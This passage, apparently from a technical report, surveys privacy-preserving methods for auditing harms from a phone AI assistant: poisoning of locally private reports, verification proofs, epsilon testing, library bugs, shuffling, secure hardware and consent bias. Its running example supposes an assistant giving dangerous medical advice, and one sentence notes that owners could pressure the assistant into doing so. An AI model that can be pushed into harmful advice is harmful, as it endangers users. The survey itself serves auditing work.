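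The HST protocol accepts only one bit from each phone. The server gives each owner a public random list that marks every medicine +1 or −1. The phone looks up the mark for its owner's medicine and reports it through randomized response. A dishonest owner can report the wrong mark, but the list determines how that report affects all the other medicines. Across many owners, these effects largely cancel.

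The protection depends on who makes the list. Li, Li and colleagues studied protocols for numerical data and found that several were more robust when the server, rather than the owners, made such random choices. HST also takes more computing than some alternatives, because the server has to process every owner's full list. It does not help with a single count, where an influence of about 1/ε per dishonest owner is unavoidable unless something else restricts what owners can send.

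In *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation*, Sun, Imola and He (2026) tested these designs with a million owners, 4,095 possible values, ε = 1 and 10% dishonest owners. Manipulation raised HST's total error to 1.7 times its level with honest owners, and raised the error of PI-RAPPOR, a compressed version of the design with one bit per value, to about 122 times that level.

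The error is high even when every report is honest. By PI-RAPPOR's variance formula, noise alone puts each count off by about 1,600 people on average, while a million owners spread evenly over 4,095 values would give only 244 per value. An error close to that level may therefore still be too large for an audit of rare values.

### Looking for suspicious patterns

The operator can also check the reports after collecting them, without changing the software on the phones. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents two such checks, which use only the reports and the protocol's settings. The first looks for individual fake reporters. Against a standard attack, its F1 score was about 0.8 in most cases, compared with 0.3 for an earlier method. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of fake reporters found with the share of flagged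 reporters who are fake.

If attackers disguise their reports well, the operator can use the second check, which detects only whether manipulation is taking place. It was 100% accurate in almost all the settings tested. But after a positive result, the operator knows only that its estimate is unreliable, not which reports to remove.

Li and colleagues also compared ways of repairing the estimate and found that the most important step was to require that no share be negative and that all shares add up to 100%. But Liao and colleagues found that a common way of enforcing this condition strengthened attacks on range queries. An operator therefore needs to test a repair on the statistic it publishes.

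Honest reports with thousands of random bits are rarely very similar, and Sun and colleagues' checks rely on this. For RAPPOR, the server discards reports that are too similar to others. For Hadamard Response, in which each phone sends a single code number, the server limits how often any one code can count. With 4,095 possible values, this limit reduced the error from about 125 times the level with honest reports to about 1.14 times.

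The limit did not help at all when there were only three possible values, because Hadamard Response then has only four codes, and honest owners send each one so often that the limit has to be very high. Yes/no reports provide even less to compare, because a false "yes" looks exactly like a real one.

These checks have other weaknesses. The experiment used identical false reports, which are easy to spot, and the proven protection against other strategies is weaker. The RAPPOR check assumes that attackers choose their reports without knowing the honest ones. Its full version also compares every pair of reports, or about 500 billion pairs for a million owners.

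### Proving that the phone added the noise correctly

An operator can instead require proof that each phone followed the protocol. Cheu and colleagues suggest software attestation, in which the device certifies that it is running unmodified code. This works only if the device's own security holds. Cryptographic methods use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a phone followed a rule without revealing its data or random numbers. These methods protect the operator from dishonest owners. Testing whether the software gives honest owners the promised ε is a separate task.

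Choosing the random numbers is the hard part, because an owner who chose them alone could pick numbers that produce the report she wants, and an operator who did so could remove the noise. Cryptographic protocols therefore combine a secret number from the owner with one from somebody else.

*Vεrity* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) presents two systems for yes/no reports, developed mainly at Google. The first, Vεrity-Auth, requires a third party that already knows the true answer, such as a hospital that has tested the phone's owner for COVID-19. The hospital supplies part of the randomness and signs the answer so that it cannot recognize the owner's later report. At an ε of about 2, the phone takes about 8 milliseconds to produce its proof, and the server takes about 4 milliseconds to check the proof and the signature.

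Vεrity-Auth prevents owners from lying about the answer or the noise, provided the third party does not help them cheat. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (Bontekoe, Asghar and Turkmen, 2025) also relies on confirmed answers. In its tests, the owner's device needed less than 2 seconds and the server needed 5 to 7 milliseconds.

When no third party knows the answer, the owner must not see the random numbers either. If she knew the phone was about to flip her answer, she could enter the opposite one. In the second system, Vεrity, the phone therefore calculates the report on encrypted numbers, and the server repeats the calculation to check it.

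Each report takes each side about 24 minutes to compute. Before the first report, setup takes each side about 42 minutes and involves more than 9 gigabytes of communication. A server would need about 47 years to process reports from a million owners one after another. One calculation can supply random bits for thousands of reports, but that only helps if the same owner sends many reports.

The proof limits a dishonest owner to the influence of about one person. The published design supports only flip probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and so on, because these take less computation to prove, so its lowest usable ε is 1.1. At that ε, a false "yes" would count for 1.5 people without the proof. Reducing 1.5 to 1 is a small gain for 24 minutes of computing. The gain would be much larger at ε = 0.1, but the design does not support an ε that low.

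Sun and colleagues avoid most of this burden by letting owners see their reports. The phone first commits to its answer and a secret number, in a form that it cannot change later and the server cannot read. The server then sends a random number. The answer and the two numbers determine a single valid report, which the phone sends with a proof. If the phone received the server's number before committing, it could keep trying new secret numbers until it got the report its owner wanted.

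In their tests, this took less than half a second per owner, including estimated network delays. They measured the computing time on server hardware, so an ordinary phone may be slower. A server could check a million reports in roughly 2.5 to 4.3 hours. The phone has to send two messages and wait for the server in between, which is inconvenient for devices that are often offline.

A dishonest owner can still withhold her report after seeing it. With 4,095 possible values and 10% dishonest owners, withholding raised the error to only about 1.2 to 1.3 times the honest level. Withholding is more effective with yes/no values, especially when ε is small. The table shows how many cases, on average, one dishonest owner whose true value is "no" adds to the estimated count if the collector sums the scores of the reports it receives.

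| What the owner can do | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send any message | 10.5 | 1.58 | 1.02 |
| Lie about her value and withhold a "no" report | 5.5 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Lie about her value only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Withhold a "no" report only | 5.0 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

The last row applies to Vεrity-Auth, where a third party has confirmed the owner's value but the owner can see the noise. Bell-Clark and colleagues also describe Vεrity-Auth+, a combined system that confirms the value and hides the noise. An owner could then base her decision to drop out only on her true value, but the system again requires the slow encrypted calculation.

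None of the proofs can detect a false value that the phone randomizes correctly, because the message has the same distribution as one from an honest owner with that value. Li and colleagues point out that nobody can tell the two apart without knowing the true data. In the running example, where 1,000 logs are actually harmful, another 1,000 owners who falsely enter "yes" would double the estimated number at any ε.

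Third-party confirmation would be hard to arrange for the phone assistant, because a hospital may know that a patient overdosed but not what the assistant told her. A phone's owner could also pressure the assistant into giving dangerous advice. Her phone would then accurately report "yes", and only someone who read the conversation could see how she got the advice.

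## Checking that the stated privacy is delivered

The accuracy figures so far assume that the phone flips answers exactly as often as its stated ε implies. If the phone adds too little noise, its owner has less protection than the operator promised. The wrong amount of noise also distorts the audit, because the operator corrects its estimates using the stated flip rate.

Estimates of rare harms are especially sensitive to such errors. At ε = 1, the phone should flip 26.9% of answers. Suppose a coding error raises this rate by 0.1 percentage points. The true ε is then 0.995, which makes no practical difference to privacy. But even if the assistant has never harmed anyone, the operator's correction turns the extra "yes" answers into an apparent harm rate of about 0.2%, which is twice the true rate in the running example.

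No one can detect the mistake from the messages alone, because a slightly higher flip rate and a few more harmful logs both produce more "yes" answers. Detecting it requires testing the phone's software on known inputs.

### Turning guesses into a lower bound on ε

The tester picks two inputs, here "yes" and "no", and runs the software many times on each. After each run, the tester looks only at the message and guesses whether the input was "yes". The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of "yes" inputs that the tester guesses correctly. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of "no" inputs that the tester mistakes for "yes". Under (ε, δ)-LDP, TPR can be at most e^ε · FPR + δ, so

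ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

For randomized response, δ is zero and the best guess of the input is the message itself. Suppose the tester runs the software 10,000 times on each input and receives "yes" 7,311 times from the "yes" input and 2,689 times from the "no" input. The ratio of these counts is 2.72, and its natural logarithm is 1.

Because chance could have made the ratio too high, the tester uses the lower end of a confidence interval for TPR and the upper end for FPR. At 99% confidence these are 71.84% and 28.16%, which give a lower bound on ε of 0.94. The table shows typical results for phones with a stated ε of 1.

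| Chance that the phone reports the truth | True ε | Lower bound from the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 1.00 | 0.94 | Passes |
| 74.1% | 1.05 | 0.99 | Passes |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.32 | Fails |
| 100% | No finite value | 7.42 | Fails |

The last row shows the highest bound that 10,000 runs on each input can give, which Arcolezi and Gambs (2023) calculate in *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols*. A phone that added no noise would therefore pass this test if its stated ε were 8. A million runs raise the highest possible bound only to about 12.

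### Stated and measured ε in local protocols

Arcolezi and Gambs ran this kind of test on eight pure ε-LDP protocols and six that also allow a small δ. They used a million runs per input, 25 to 200 possible values and stated ε values from 0.25 to 10.

Only the version of randomized response for many values consistently gave a measured ε close to the stated one. In an example with a stated ε of 2, the measured ε was at least 1 for several other protocols and lowest for binary local hashing, at a little over 0.5. The gap between stated and measured ε usually widened as the number of possible values grew.

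Arcolezi and Gambs suggest that the attacks are too weak or the theoretical guarantees too pessimistic. For binary local hashing, a short calculation shows the attack is too weak. In this protocol, the phone uses a random rule to sort all possible values into two groups. It sends the rule and uses randomized response to report which group contains its owner's value.

Suppose there are 100 medicines and the tester wants to distinguish aspirin from ibuprofen at ε = 2. The attack picks a medicine at random from the reported group of about 50. It names aspirin about 1.76% of the time when the input is aspirin and 1% of the time when it is ibuprofen, so the measured ε is ln 1.76, or 0.57. Even without noise, the 1.76% would rise only to 2%, so the measured ε can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69, with this attack.

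A better attack guesses aspirin only when the reported group contains aspirin but not ibuprofen. This happens 44% of the time with aspirin and 6% of the time with ibuprofen, which gives the full ε of 2. An operator that relied on the weaker attack might conclude that it could safely reduce the noise.

Arcolezi and Gambs also tested the hashing step without noise and still measured an ε below 1. But each message then reveals with certainty which half of the medicines includes the owner's, so no finite ε can be guaranteed. Arcolezi and Gambs acknowledge that hashing alone has no proven privacy guarantee.

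### Repeat reports and the wrong privacy unit

Testing a single message doesn't measure the privacy loss of an owner who sends many. Suppose the operator states ε = 1, but the phone sends an answer to the same question every week with fresh noise. After 25 weeks, the majority answer is right 99.3% of the time, which corresponds to a measured ε of about 5.

Composition gives a total privacy loss of 25. An observer learns that much only if all 25 messages agree, which happens about 0.04% of the time. The guarantee has to cover that rare case, while the measured value of 5 describes what the majority answer reveals.

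Google's RAPPOR and Microsoft's Windows system reduce this problem by storing a noisy answer and reusing it, a method called memoization, but Apple's system does not. Arcolezi and Gambs tested 5 to 500 reports with fresh noise. With at least 250 reports, each with an ε of at least 0.75, the measured ε reached the test's ceiling of about 12 for every pure protocol except many-valued randomized response. The total ε in those cases was at least 187.5.

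The choice of inputs also determines which privacy unit the tester checks. A test of a single weight in *LDP-FL* could confirm ε = 1 even though a client's whole contribution has a total ε of a million. To check a guarantee for a whole record, the tester needs two records that differ in every field the guarantee covers. Testing LATENT on two such bit strings would have exposed its accounting error.

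### Errors in privacy software

Arcolezi and Gambs found a bug in version 1.1.2 of pure-LDP, a Python package. The package includes protocols that, like Apple's emoji counter, randomize a row of bits containing a single 1. It first set each bit to 1 with the probability meant for false values. It then gave the true value's bit a second chance to become 1 without first resetting it to 0, so that bit was 1 too often.

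For the symmetric version of the protocol at a stated ε of 1, the true bit should be 1 with probability 62.2%, but the bug raises this to 76.5%, which makes the true ε 1.68. At a stated ε of 0.25, the true ε is 1.23, almost five times the stated value. With the standard correction at a stated ε of 1, the operator would also overestimate every count by about 58% on average.

The audit detected the bug only when the stated ε was below 1, because the attack was too weak at higher values. The package's developer fixed the bug after Arcolezi and Gambs reported it.

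Testing only the final output also gives developers little help in finding a mistake. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents Re:cord-play, a tool that inspects the program's internal steps. It runs the program on one dataset and records what enters and leaves each step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a dataset that differs by one person, but makes each noisy step return its output from the first run. If anything outside those steps changes, private data has leaked without noise being added.

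The tool also checks whether one person can change the input to a noisy step by more than the program assumes. In *Privacy in theory, bugs in practice*, Erb and Fitzsimons describe a program that counts records and doubles the result. The input to the noisy step is 6 with three records and 8 with four, so one person changes it by 2. If the program assumes a change of at most 1, it adds half the necessary noise, and the true ε is twice the stated one.

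Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. They stopped testing each implementation at the first bug, so there may be more violations. The table shows some of the errors.

| Library | Error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Limits extreme values, then uses the original data anyway | One extreme record can outweigh the noise |
| Diffprivlib | Uses a feature's lower limit where it needs the larger of two limits | Too little noise |
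| Synthcity | Uses a formula that can set the noise to zero | Some true values appear in the output |
| MOSTLY AI | Runs two private steps but counts the budget for one | The true cost can be 2ε |
| Opacus | Uses the exact dataset size, which should be private | The output may reveal whether someone is in a small dataset |

These libraries mainly serve central systems, but a phone would make the same mistake as SmartNoise if it limited a value and then randomized the original value instead of the limited one. Many programs also mishandled infinite values and "not a number", a code for an undefined result that can pass checks on a value's size. Among the libraries Cebere and colleagues tested for this, only Google's handled such inputs correctly throughout.

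The new tool must control the program's random numbers to repeat a run, so it can't test software that draws them from special hardware unless the tester can replace that source. Erb and Fitzsimons report that the maintainers of several audited libraries have agreed to add these checks to their routine tests.

### Why passing a test is not proof

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers on privacy auditing. The researchers looked for tests that run the training or data-release program only once or twice, leave it unmodified and measure an ε close to the true one. Existing methods do all three only for simple mechanisms, such as randomized response.

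The best single-run test of DP-SGD that Annamalai and colleagues found measured an ε of about 4.5 when the theoretical ε was 8, even with access to every intermediate model and the ability to insert artificial gradients. An implementation whose true ε was well above its stated value could therefore pass such a test. They also found papers with invalid confidence intervals and papers that did not specify which change to the dataset their ε covered.

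They overstate what passing a test shows when they write that users can then be assured of the guarantee at the chosen confidence level. In the test above, 99% confidence limits the risk of wrongly flagging a sound program, but it does not give a program that passes a 99% chance of being sound. For example, the hashing protocol without noise would pass almost every time if its stated ε were 1 and the tester used the weaker attack.

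Bellet (2025), in *Auditing Privacy in Machine Learning*, makes the same point about membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Successful guesses can disprove a privacy claim, but the claim isn't proven when an attack fails, because a stronger one might succeed.

A test can also miss a fault that occurs rarely or only for certain inputs. Suppose a bug makes the phone attach the original conversation to one message in 10,000. A test with 10,000 runs on each of two inputs would miss it about 14% of the time. If a million phones each sent one message, about 100 conversations would leak.

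A mathematical proof covers every input and every possible message, but it applies to a program only if the program follows the algorithm in the proof. Cryptographic methods can show that a phone followed a given algorithm, but not that the algorithm provides the claimed ε. An operator therefore needs both a correct proof and evidence that the phones run the algorithm it covers.

### Whether equal ε means equal protection

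Local and central systems that deliver the same stated ε may still not protect people equally in practice. *Assessing Differentially Private Deep Learning with Membership Inference* (Bernau, Grassal and colleagues, 2020) compared them by attacking trained neural networks. Some attacks used only a model's predictions, while others also used its internal values and half of the true training records. The table shows noise levels at which the stronger attacks did about as well as guessing.

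| Training data | Local ε for a whole record | Central ε |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 6,382 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Shopping carts | 60 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Research collaborations | 2,000 | 1.7 |
| Photographs of faces | 6,250 | 1.5 to 2.1 |

The local values are so large partly because Bernau and colleagues add up ε over every feature in a record. A hospital record with 6,382 yes/no features and ε = 1 for each has a total ε of 6,382. Central noise balanced accuracy and protection better on the face data, while local noise did better on artificial shopping data whose training and test records followed different patterns.

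On the face and research collaboration data, heavy noise also made the models predict only the most common class. An attacker can learn little about individual records from such a model, but it is also of little use to the operator.

These results show that ε alone is a poor way to compare the two kinds of system. They do not show that a local ε of 6,382 is safe, because the attacks target the finished model, whereas LDP is meant to protect owners from the operator, which holds the noisy records. Suppose the operator knows two patients' true records, which differ in 100 features, and wants to know which patient sent a noisy record. With ε = 1 per feature, it can compare the noisy record with both true records on those features and identify the right patient more than 99.999% of the time.

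Membership inference is useful for estimating what outsiders can learn from a released model, but it does not measure what the operator can learn from the messages. The score that Bernau and colleagues use also averages over many records, so it can hide a few people who are much easier to identify.

### What NIST advises

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its final guidance on evaluating differential privacy claims, Special Publication 800-226, in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*). The guidance describes "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in applying the theory.

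In their 2023 draft, Near and Darais compare writing differentially private software to writing cryptography, because both are easy to get wrong, and recommend using existing libraries where possible. Cebere and colleagues found violations that show the choice of library matters. They recommend OpenDP and Tumult Analytics, which build programs from checked components and automatically track how much one person can affect each result.

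Near and Darais also warn that two guarantees with the same ε and δ are not directly comparable if their privacy units differ. They add that a leak of stored raw data would nullify the guarantee for that dataset. Under LDP, raw data could still leak from the phone.

The draft describes itself as a first step towards standards that would make it possible to certify systems. In September 2025, NIST also released a draft proposal for a public registry of differential privacy deployments.

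## Arrangements that protect owners and still allow an audit

Much less noise is needed if reports from many phones together hide each value, or if someone adds noise once to the total, but the owner then has to trust more than her own phone. The table shows roughly how many people an auditor needs to measure a harm rate of 0.1% to within 10%. Every arrangement except the raw sample provides ε = 1 for one report per person, and shuffling also allows a δ of one in a billion.

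| Arrangement | Whom the owner must trust | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Local noise only | Nobody beyond her own phone | 92 million |
| Tests at hospitals with 1,000 patients each | Her hospital | 300,000 |
| Shuffled messages | The shuffler and enough other owners | 162,000 |
| Encrypted addition | Enough other owners | 102,000 |
| Secure hardware | The chip maker and the published software | 102,000 |
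| Trusted holder | The holder | 102,000 |
| Raw sample given with consent | The auditor | 100,000, if consent is unrelated to harm |

### Shuffling the messages

A shuffler is a service that sits between the phones and the operator. Each phone adds a little randomness to its answer and encrypts it so that only the operator can read it. The shuffler removes the sender's address, puts the messages in random order and passes them on. The operator learns how many phones sent "yes" but not which ones.

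Suppose each of a million phones has a 1 in 10,000 chance of flipping its answer. About 100 answers will be false, which is enough to hide any one person at ε = 1 from someone who sees only the shuffled messages. The noise typically shifts the count by 10 people, compared with 960 under local noise and 1.4 with a trusted holder.

If the shuffler reveals to the operator who sent each message, the owner is protected only by the noise her own phone adds, which at this flip rate gives ε = 9.2. A "yes" would then make it 91% likely that her log is harmful. Her protection also depends on other owners' phones adding their share of the noise. The operator can limit the damage from a dishonest shuffler by having phones flip 1.8% of answers, which guarantees ε = 4 whatever the shuffler does. The count is then off by about 138 people, which is still accurate enough to detect 1,000 harmful logs.

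According to *SoK*, a review of cryptographic learning with differential privacy (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), the error in a count of n people grows as √n with local noise but only as log n with shuffling. With central noise, the error stays constant. The review also cites a local system at Google that missed a signal common to a million users despite billions of reports.

The advantage can be even larger for histograms. Balcer and Cheu's *Separating Local & Shuffled Differential Privacy via Histograms* (2019) describes a shuffled protocol whose largest error does not depend on the number of categories. Under local noise, that error grows with the number of categories, because a few of the thousands of empty ones will look populated by chance. In the shuffled protocol, phones send dummy messages for every category, and the operator reports zero unless a category receives more messages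 than the dummies could explain. Empty categories therefore always come out as zero, but a harm with only a few cases can too. Each phone also has to send roughly as many messages as there are categories.

Balcer and Cheu also proved that shuffling has this advantage only if phones can send more than one message or δ can be greater than zero.

Shuffling makes it practical to estimate rare harms. It also lets auditors compare age groups if each phone sends its owner's age group and refusal result in one message. It does not help an auditor inspect a single record, since it removes the link between the message and its sender.

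### Adding encrypted values

In secure aggregation, the operator learns the sum of the owners' values without seeing any individual value. Suppose two phones hold the values 1 and 0 and agree on a secret random number, 57. The first adds it to its value and sends 58, and the second subtracts it and sends −57. The operator adds the messages and gets 1. With many phones, every pair shares a secret number, and the phones use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so each message looks random.

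Hiding the individual values is not enough, because the sum may still reveal something about one person. Each phone therefore also adds a small share of the noise. With 100 phones, each share needs only a hundredth of the variance that a trusted holder would add. But a phone's owner knows her own share and can subtract it from the result. If up to t of n owners might pool what they know, each share needs a variance of

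σ²/(n − t),

where σ² is the variance a trusted holder would use. If 99 of the 100 might collude, every phone has to add the full amount, and the total noise has 100 times the variance.

Capano and colleagues measured this effect by training a small neural network of about 90,000 parameters on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The federated systems used 100 clients per round.

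| Training method | MNIST, ε = 1 | MNIST, ε = 8 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 1 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted holder with all the data | 95.8% | 96.4% | 82.8% | 83.9% |
| Servers compute on encrypted data | 95.6% | 96.5% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| Federated, central noise | 87.1% | 90.0% | 78.0% | 82.7% |
| Federated, half the clients may collude | 80.0% | 87.7% | 69.5% | 82.3% |
| Federated, all other clients may collude | 15.2% | 72.7% | 13.1% | 59.2% |
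| Federated, local noise | 39.6% | 69.6% | 16.7% | 63.7% |

Without privacy noise, federated training reached 92.3% accuracy on MNIST. At ε = 1, central noise lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points and local noise by about 53. Most of that difference disappears if an owner requires protection against all the other owners colluding, and at ε = 1 the encrypted system then does worse than local noise.

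Computing on encrypted data nearly matches the trusted holder, but one step on a batch of 500 images took about 21 minutes, mostly because clipping each example's gradient is difficult under encryption. A federated step on a smaller batch took a quarter of a second. At these speeds, only the federated method looks remotely practical for a large language model.

An auditor can use secure aggregation to count harms or compare groups almost as accurately as if a trusted party held the data. Each new question requires a new round of messages. The operator also can't inspect individual model updates, so it can't trace a fault in the model to the client that caused it.

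### Adding central noise inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory and can prove which program it is running. It can keep the machine's operator from reading the data inside. Google Research uses such hardware to train models for its Gboard keyboard.

The phone encrypts its raw training data and attaches an access policy listing the only programs that may process the data. A key service gives the decryption key only to those programs. The service and the programs all run in secure hardware. The programs train the model with central noise and release the result. Before uploading, the phone checks that a public log contains the policy and the key service's software. Outsiders can inspect the log and the source code.

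In Google's earlier system, phones computed model updates themselves. Over 38 days of training a Japanese model, it used data from 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices and favoured those that were available often or at unpopular times. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all equally. Wider coverage would also help an audit, because a sample of phones that are often plugged in may not represent other owners.

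Google Research also tested an English model on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. The new model matched the existing one on typing speed and how often users changed suggestions, and it trained in three weeks instead of two months. Its privacy budget was a third as large, at 0.215 instead of 0.641 in zCDP, another measure of privacy loss. A standard conversion at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ gives a smaller improvement in ε, from about 8.3 to 4.7.

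Both keyboard systems used central noise, so the test does not measure how much central noise improves on local noise. The largest models trained this way so far have 10 million parameters, far fewer than a modern assistant has.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system that is closer to what an auditor needs. A language model classifies each upload separately inside the hardware, and only a differentially private summary leaves it. Google has used this method with a four-billion-parameter Gemma model to find the topics of transcripts in its Recorder app.

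For the phone assistant, the model could read whole conversations and count those with dangerous advice, so the audit would not rely on a small classifier on each phone. The auditor could also change the question after collection if the access policy allows another use of the uploads and the keys have not expired.

The public log does not record which question the operator asked. Cheu and colleagues leave the language model's instructions out of the access policy because the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on them. An outsider can confirm that the operator's count was private, but needs the instructions and the model to judge whether it measures dangerous advice. The current system also treats each upload as a separate privacy unit, so an owner who uploads every week has no fixed total ε.

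The owner must trust the chip maker not to collude with the operator. Secure hardware can also leak information through the length of encrypted files, a program's running time or its pattern of memory access. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not yet prevent such leaks.

Secure hardware could support harm estimates, group comparisons and tests of a model on owners' real prompts. An investigator cannot open an individual conversation, because the access policy allows only results with noise added. A new policy could permit such access for future uploads, but the change would appear in the log available to phones and outside observers.

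### A trusted holder and the cost to a language model

Owners can send their raw data to a trusted holder, which trains the model with DP-SGD. The holder can let an auditor examine the records, which makes all four audit tasks possible. Owners have to trust the holder's staff and security, and anyone who can force the holder to hand data over. Differential privacy limits what the finished model reveals, but an auditor who reads the records still sees the raw data.

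Google's VaultGemma, the one-billion-parameter model tested for social bias earlier, was trained with central noise. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) reports that it performs about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained without privacy noise roughly five years earlier. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Local noise at the same ε would make the text unintelligible.

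*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* makes another comparison, scored in points instead of years. It measures the share of factual claims in a model's text that are correct.

| Topic | Gemma-3-1B, no privacy noise | VaultGemma-1B | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51.9% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Science | 50.4% | 39.5% | 39.1% |

On science, VaultGemma scores about the same as GPT-2, a model from 2019. It does much better than GPT-2 on AI, but GPT-2's training data predate many recent developments in that field. The 9 to 11 point gap between VaultGemma and Gemma-3-1B is partly due to differences in training data and design, so it is only a rough estimate of the effect of noise.

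Google chose VaultGemma's training settings with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's training loss from its size and training budget. In private training, the loss depends mainly on the model's size, the number of training steps and the ratio of added noise to batch size. Because DP-SGD adds noise to the sum of the gradients, a batch ten times as large leaves a tenth as much noise in the average gradient.

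A larger batch takes more computing power. Sinha and McKenna found that developers training with privacy should use a much smaller model and much larger batches than they would without it. They also found that raising ε brings diminishing returns unless the developer also adds computing power or data, so an operator that weakens owners' privacy may gain little accuracy.

When Sinha and McKenna gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data, they found no sign that it could reproduce the next 50. A fact that appears in only one sequence should have almost no effect on the model, but a fact that appears in many can still be learned. The privacy guarantee therefore doesn't cover all of a person's writing if that writing fills many sequences.

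The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) warns against calling a model private when only its fine-tuning used differential privacy, since its original training data remain exposed. An operator that fine-tunes a public model on owners' conversations can use differential privacy to protect those conversations, but this does not protect the original training data.

### Testing where the data are

The operator can also send the model to the data. A hospital could run the assistant on its own patients' questions, compare the answers with the patients' true records and return only a few totals. Patients must trust the hospital, which already holds their records, and the hospital must trust that the test software does not leak them.

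If a hospital with 1,000 patients adds noise once to a total at ε = 1, the total typically changes by 1.4 patients. Randomizing each patient's answer separately would produce an error of about 30 patients. The hospital can also use true ages to compare groups. With 500 older and 500 younger patients, noise would change the estimated gap in refusal rates by about 0.4 percentage points, much less than the sampling error of 2.7 points.

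Hospital staff can investigate a single incident on site and tell the auditor what they found. The auditor has to trust their account, and a hospital that chose the assistant may not want to report that the assistant harmed patients. Independent inspectors could visit the hospital, but patients would have to trust them too.

The same approach gains much less on phones. Each phone holds only one owner's data, so if it adds local noise to its result, the auditor needs as many reports as before. Running the test on the true conversation improves the measurement but does not reduce this noise, although combining on-phone testing with secure aggregation can. Phones may also be unable to run the cloud model or a good classifier, a limitation that led Cheu and colleagues to move the analysis into secure hardware.

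### A raw sample given with consent

The simplest way to get true records is to ask owners for them. The operator invites a random sample of owners to share their conversations, explains who will read them and for how long, and gives an auditor the logs of those who agree. If owners' decisions to share are unrelated to whether their conversations are harmful, the auditor needs 100,000 logs, rather than 92 million noisy reports, to measure a 0.1% rate of harmful logs to within 10%. About 100 of those logs would be harmful, and the auditor could read them in full.

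But people may be less willing to share a conversation about an overdose than one about a recipe. Suppose a share a of owners with harmful logs consent and a share b of the others do. If the true harm rate is π, the rate among the shared logs is

πa / (πa + (1 − π)b).

For a rare harm, this is close to π · a/b. If 30% of owners with harmful logs consent and 60% of other owners do, a true rate of 0.1% appears as 0.05%.

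Collecting more logs narrows the confidence interval around the wrong rate without reducing the bias. With 100,000 shared logs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.036% to 0.064%, which already excludes the true rate. With 10 million, it would run from 0.049% to 0.051%. A locally private survey of about 3.7 million owners at ε = 1 would have a standard error as large as this bias. With more owners, its estimate would typically be closer to the true rate than one from a biased raw sample of any size.

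The bias can also go the other way, since people the assistant harmed may be keen to report it. Without some assumption about those who refuse, the consented sample barely limits what the overall rate could be. If 60% of owners consent and 0.05% of their logs are harmful, the rate among all owners could be anywhere from 0.03% to 40.03%.

Auditors often correct a sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, such as older people. Weighting by age works only if owners with harmful logs are as likely to consent as other owners of the same age, so it does not remove the bias if people refuse because of the harmful conversation.

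A comparison of rates over time may still be valid. If a fix halves the true rate from 0.1% to 0.05% and a/b stays at one half, the rate in the sample also halves, from 0.05% to 0.025%. But news coverage of the harm could change who consents and make a fix look more or less effective than it was.

A better design uses private reports to measure how often harm occurs and logs from consenting owners to understand the cases. All phones, including those of owners who refuse to share their logs, could send a yes/no report through secure aggregation or secure hardware. Comparing the harm rate among all owners with the rate among those who consented would show how biased the consenting sample is. Reports with local noise could also reveal this bias for common harms, but for a harm with a 0.1% rate, even 10 million reports would have a standard error of 0.03 percentage points, too large to reliably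 detect a bias of 0.05 points.

This design still assumes that owners who refuse to share a log will send a private report. Owners can also decline to send the report, though stronger privacy may persuade more of them to take part.

An auditor investigating a single incident needs only one person's consent. For example, a patient who took a dangerous dose can hand over her own conversation, and bias in a wider sample does not affect the investigation.

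### What the EU AI Act requires

European law requires some developers to look for bias but limits the data they can use to do so. Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Developers of these systems must examine training, validation and test data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also identify gaps in the data and how to address them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors".

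The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, deleted Article 10(5), which had let developers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias, and moved that permission to a new Article 4a. The new article also covers developers of other AI systems and the organizations that use them, but it does not require these additional groups to check for bias.

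The permission already applies. The duties in Article 10 start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A general phone assistant would not usually fall under Article 10, but one that its developer sells to guide medical treatment might.

Article 4a of the EU AI Act, *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, allows developers to use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, cannot do the job effectively. Developers must protect the data, record why they needed them, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. They may not give other parties access. The sensitive categories include health, ethnicity and religion but not age, so comparing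 older and younger owners would not by itself require this permission.

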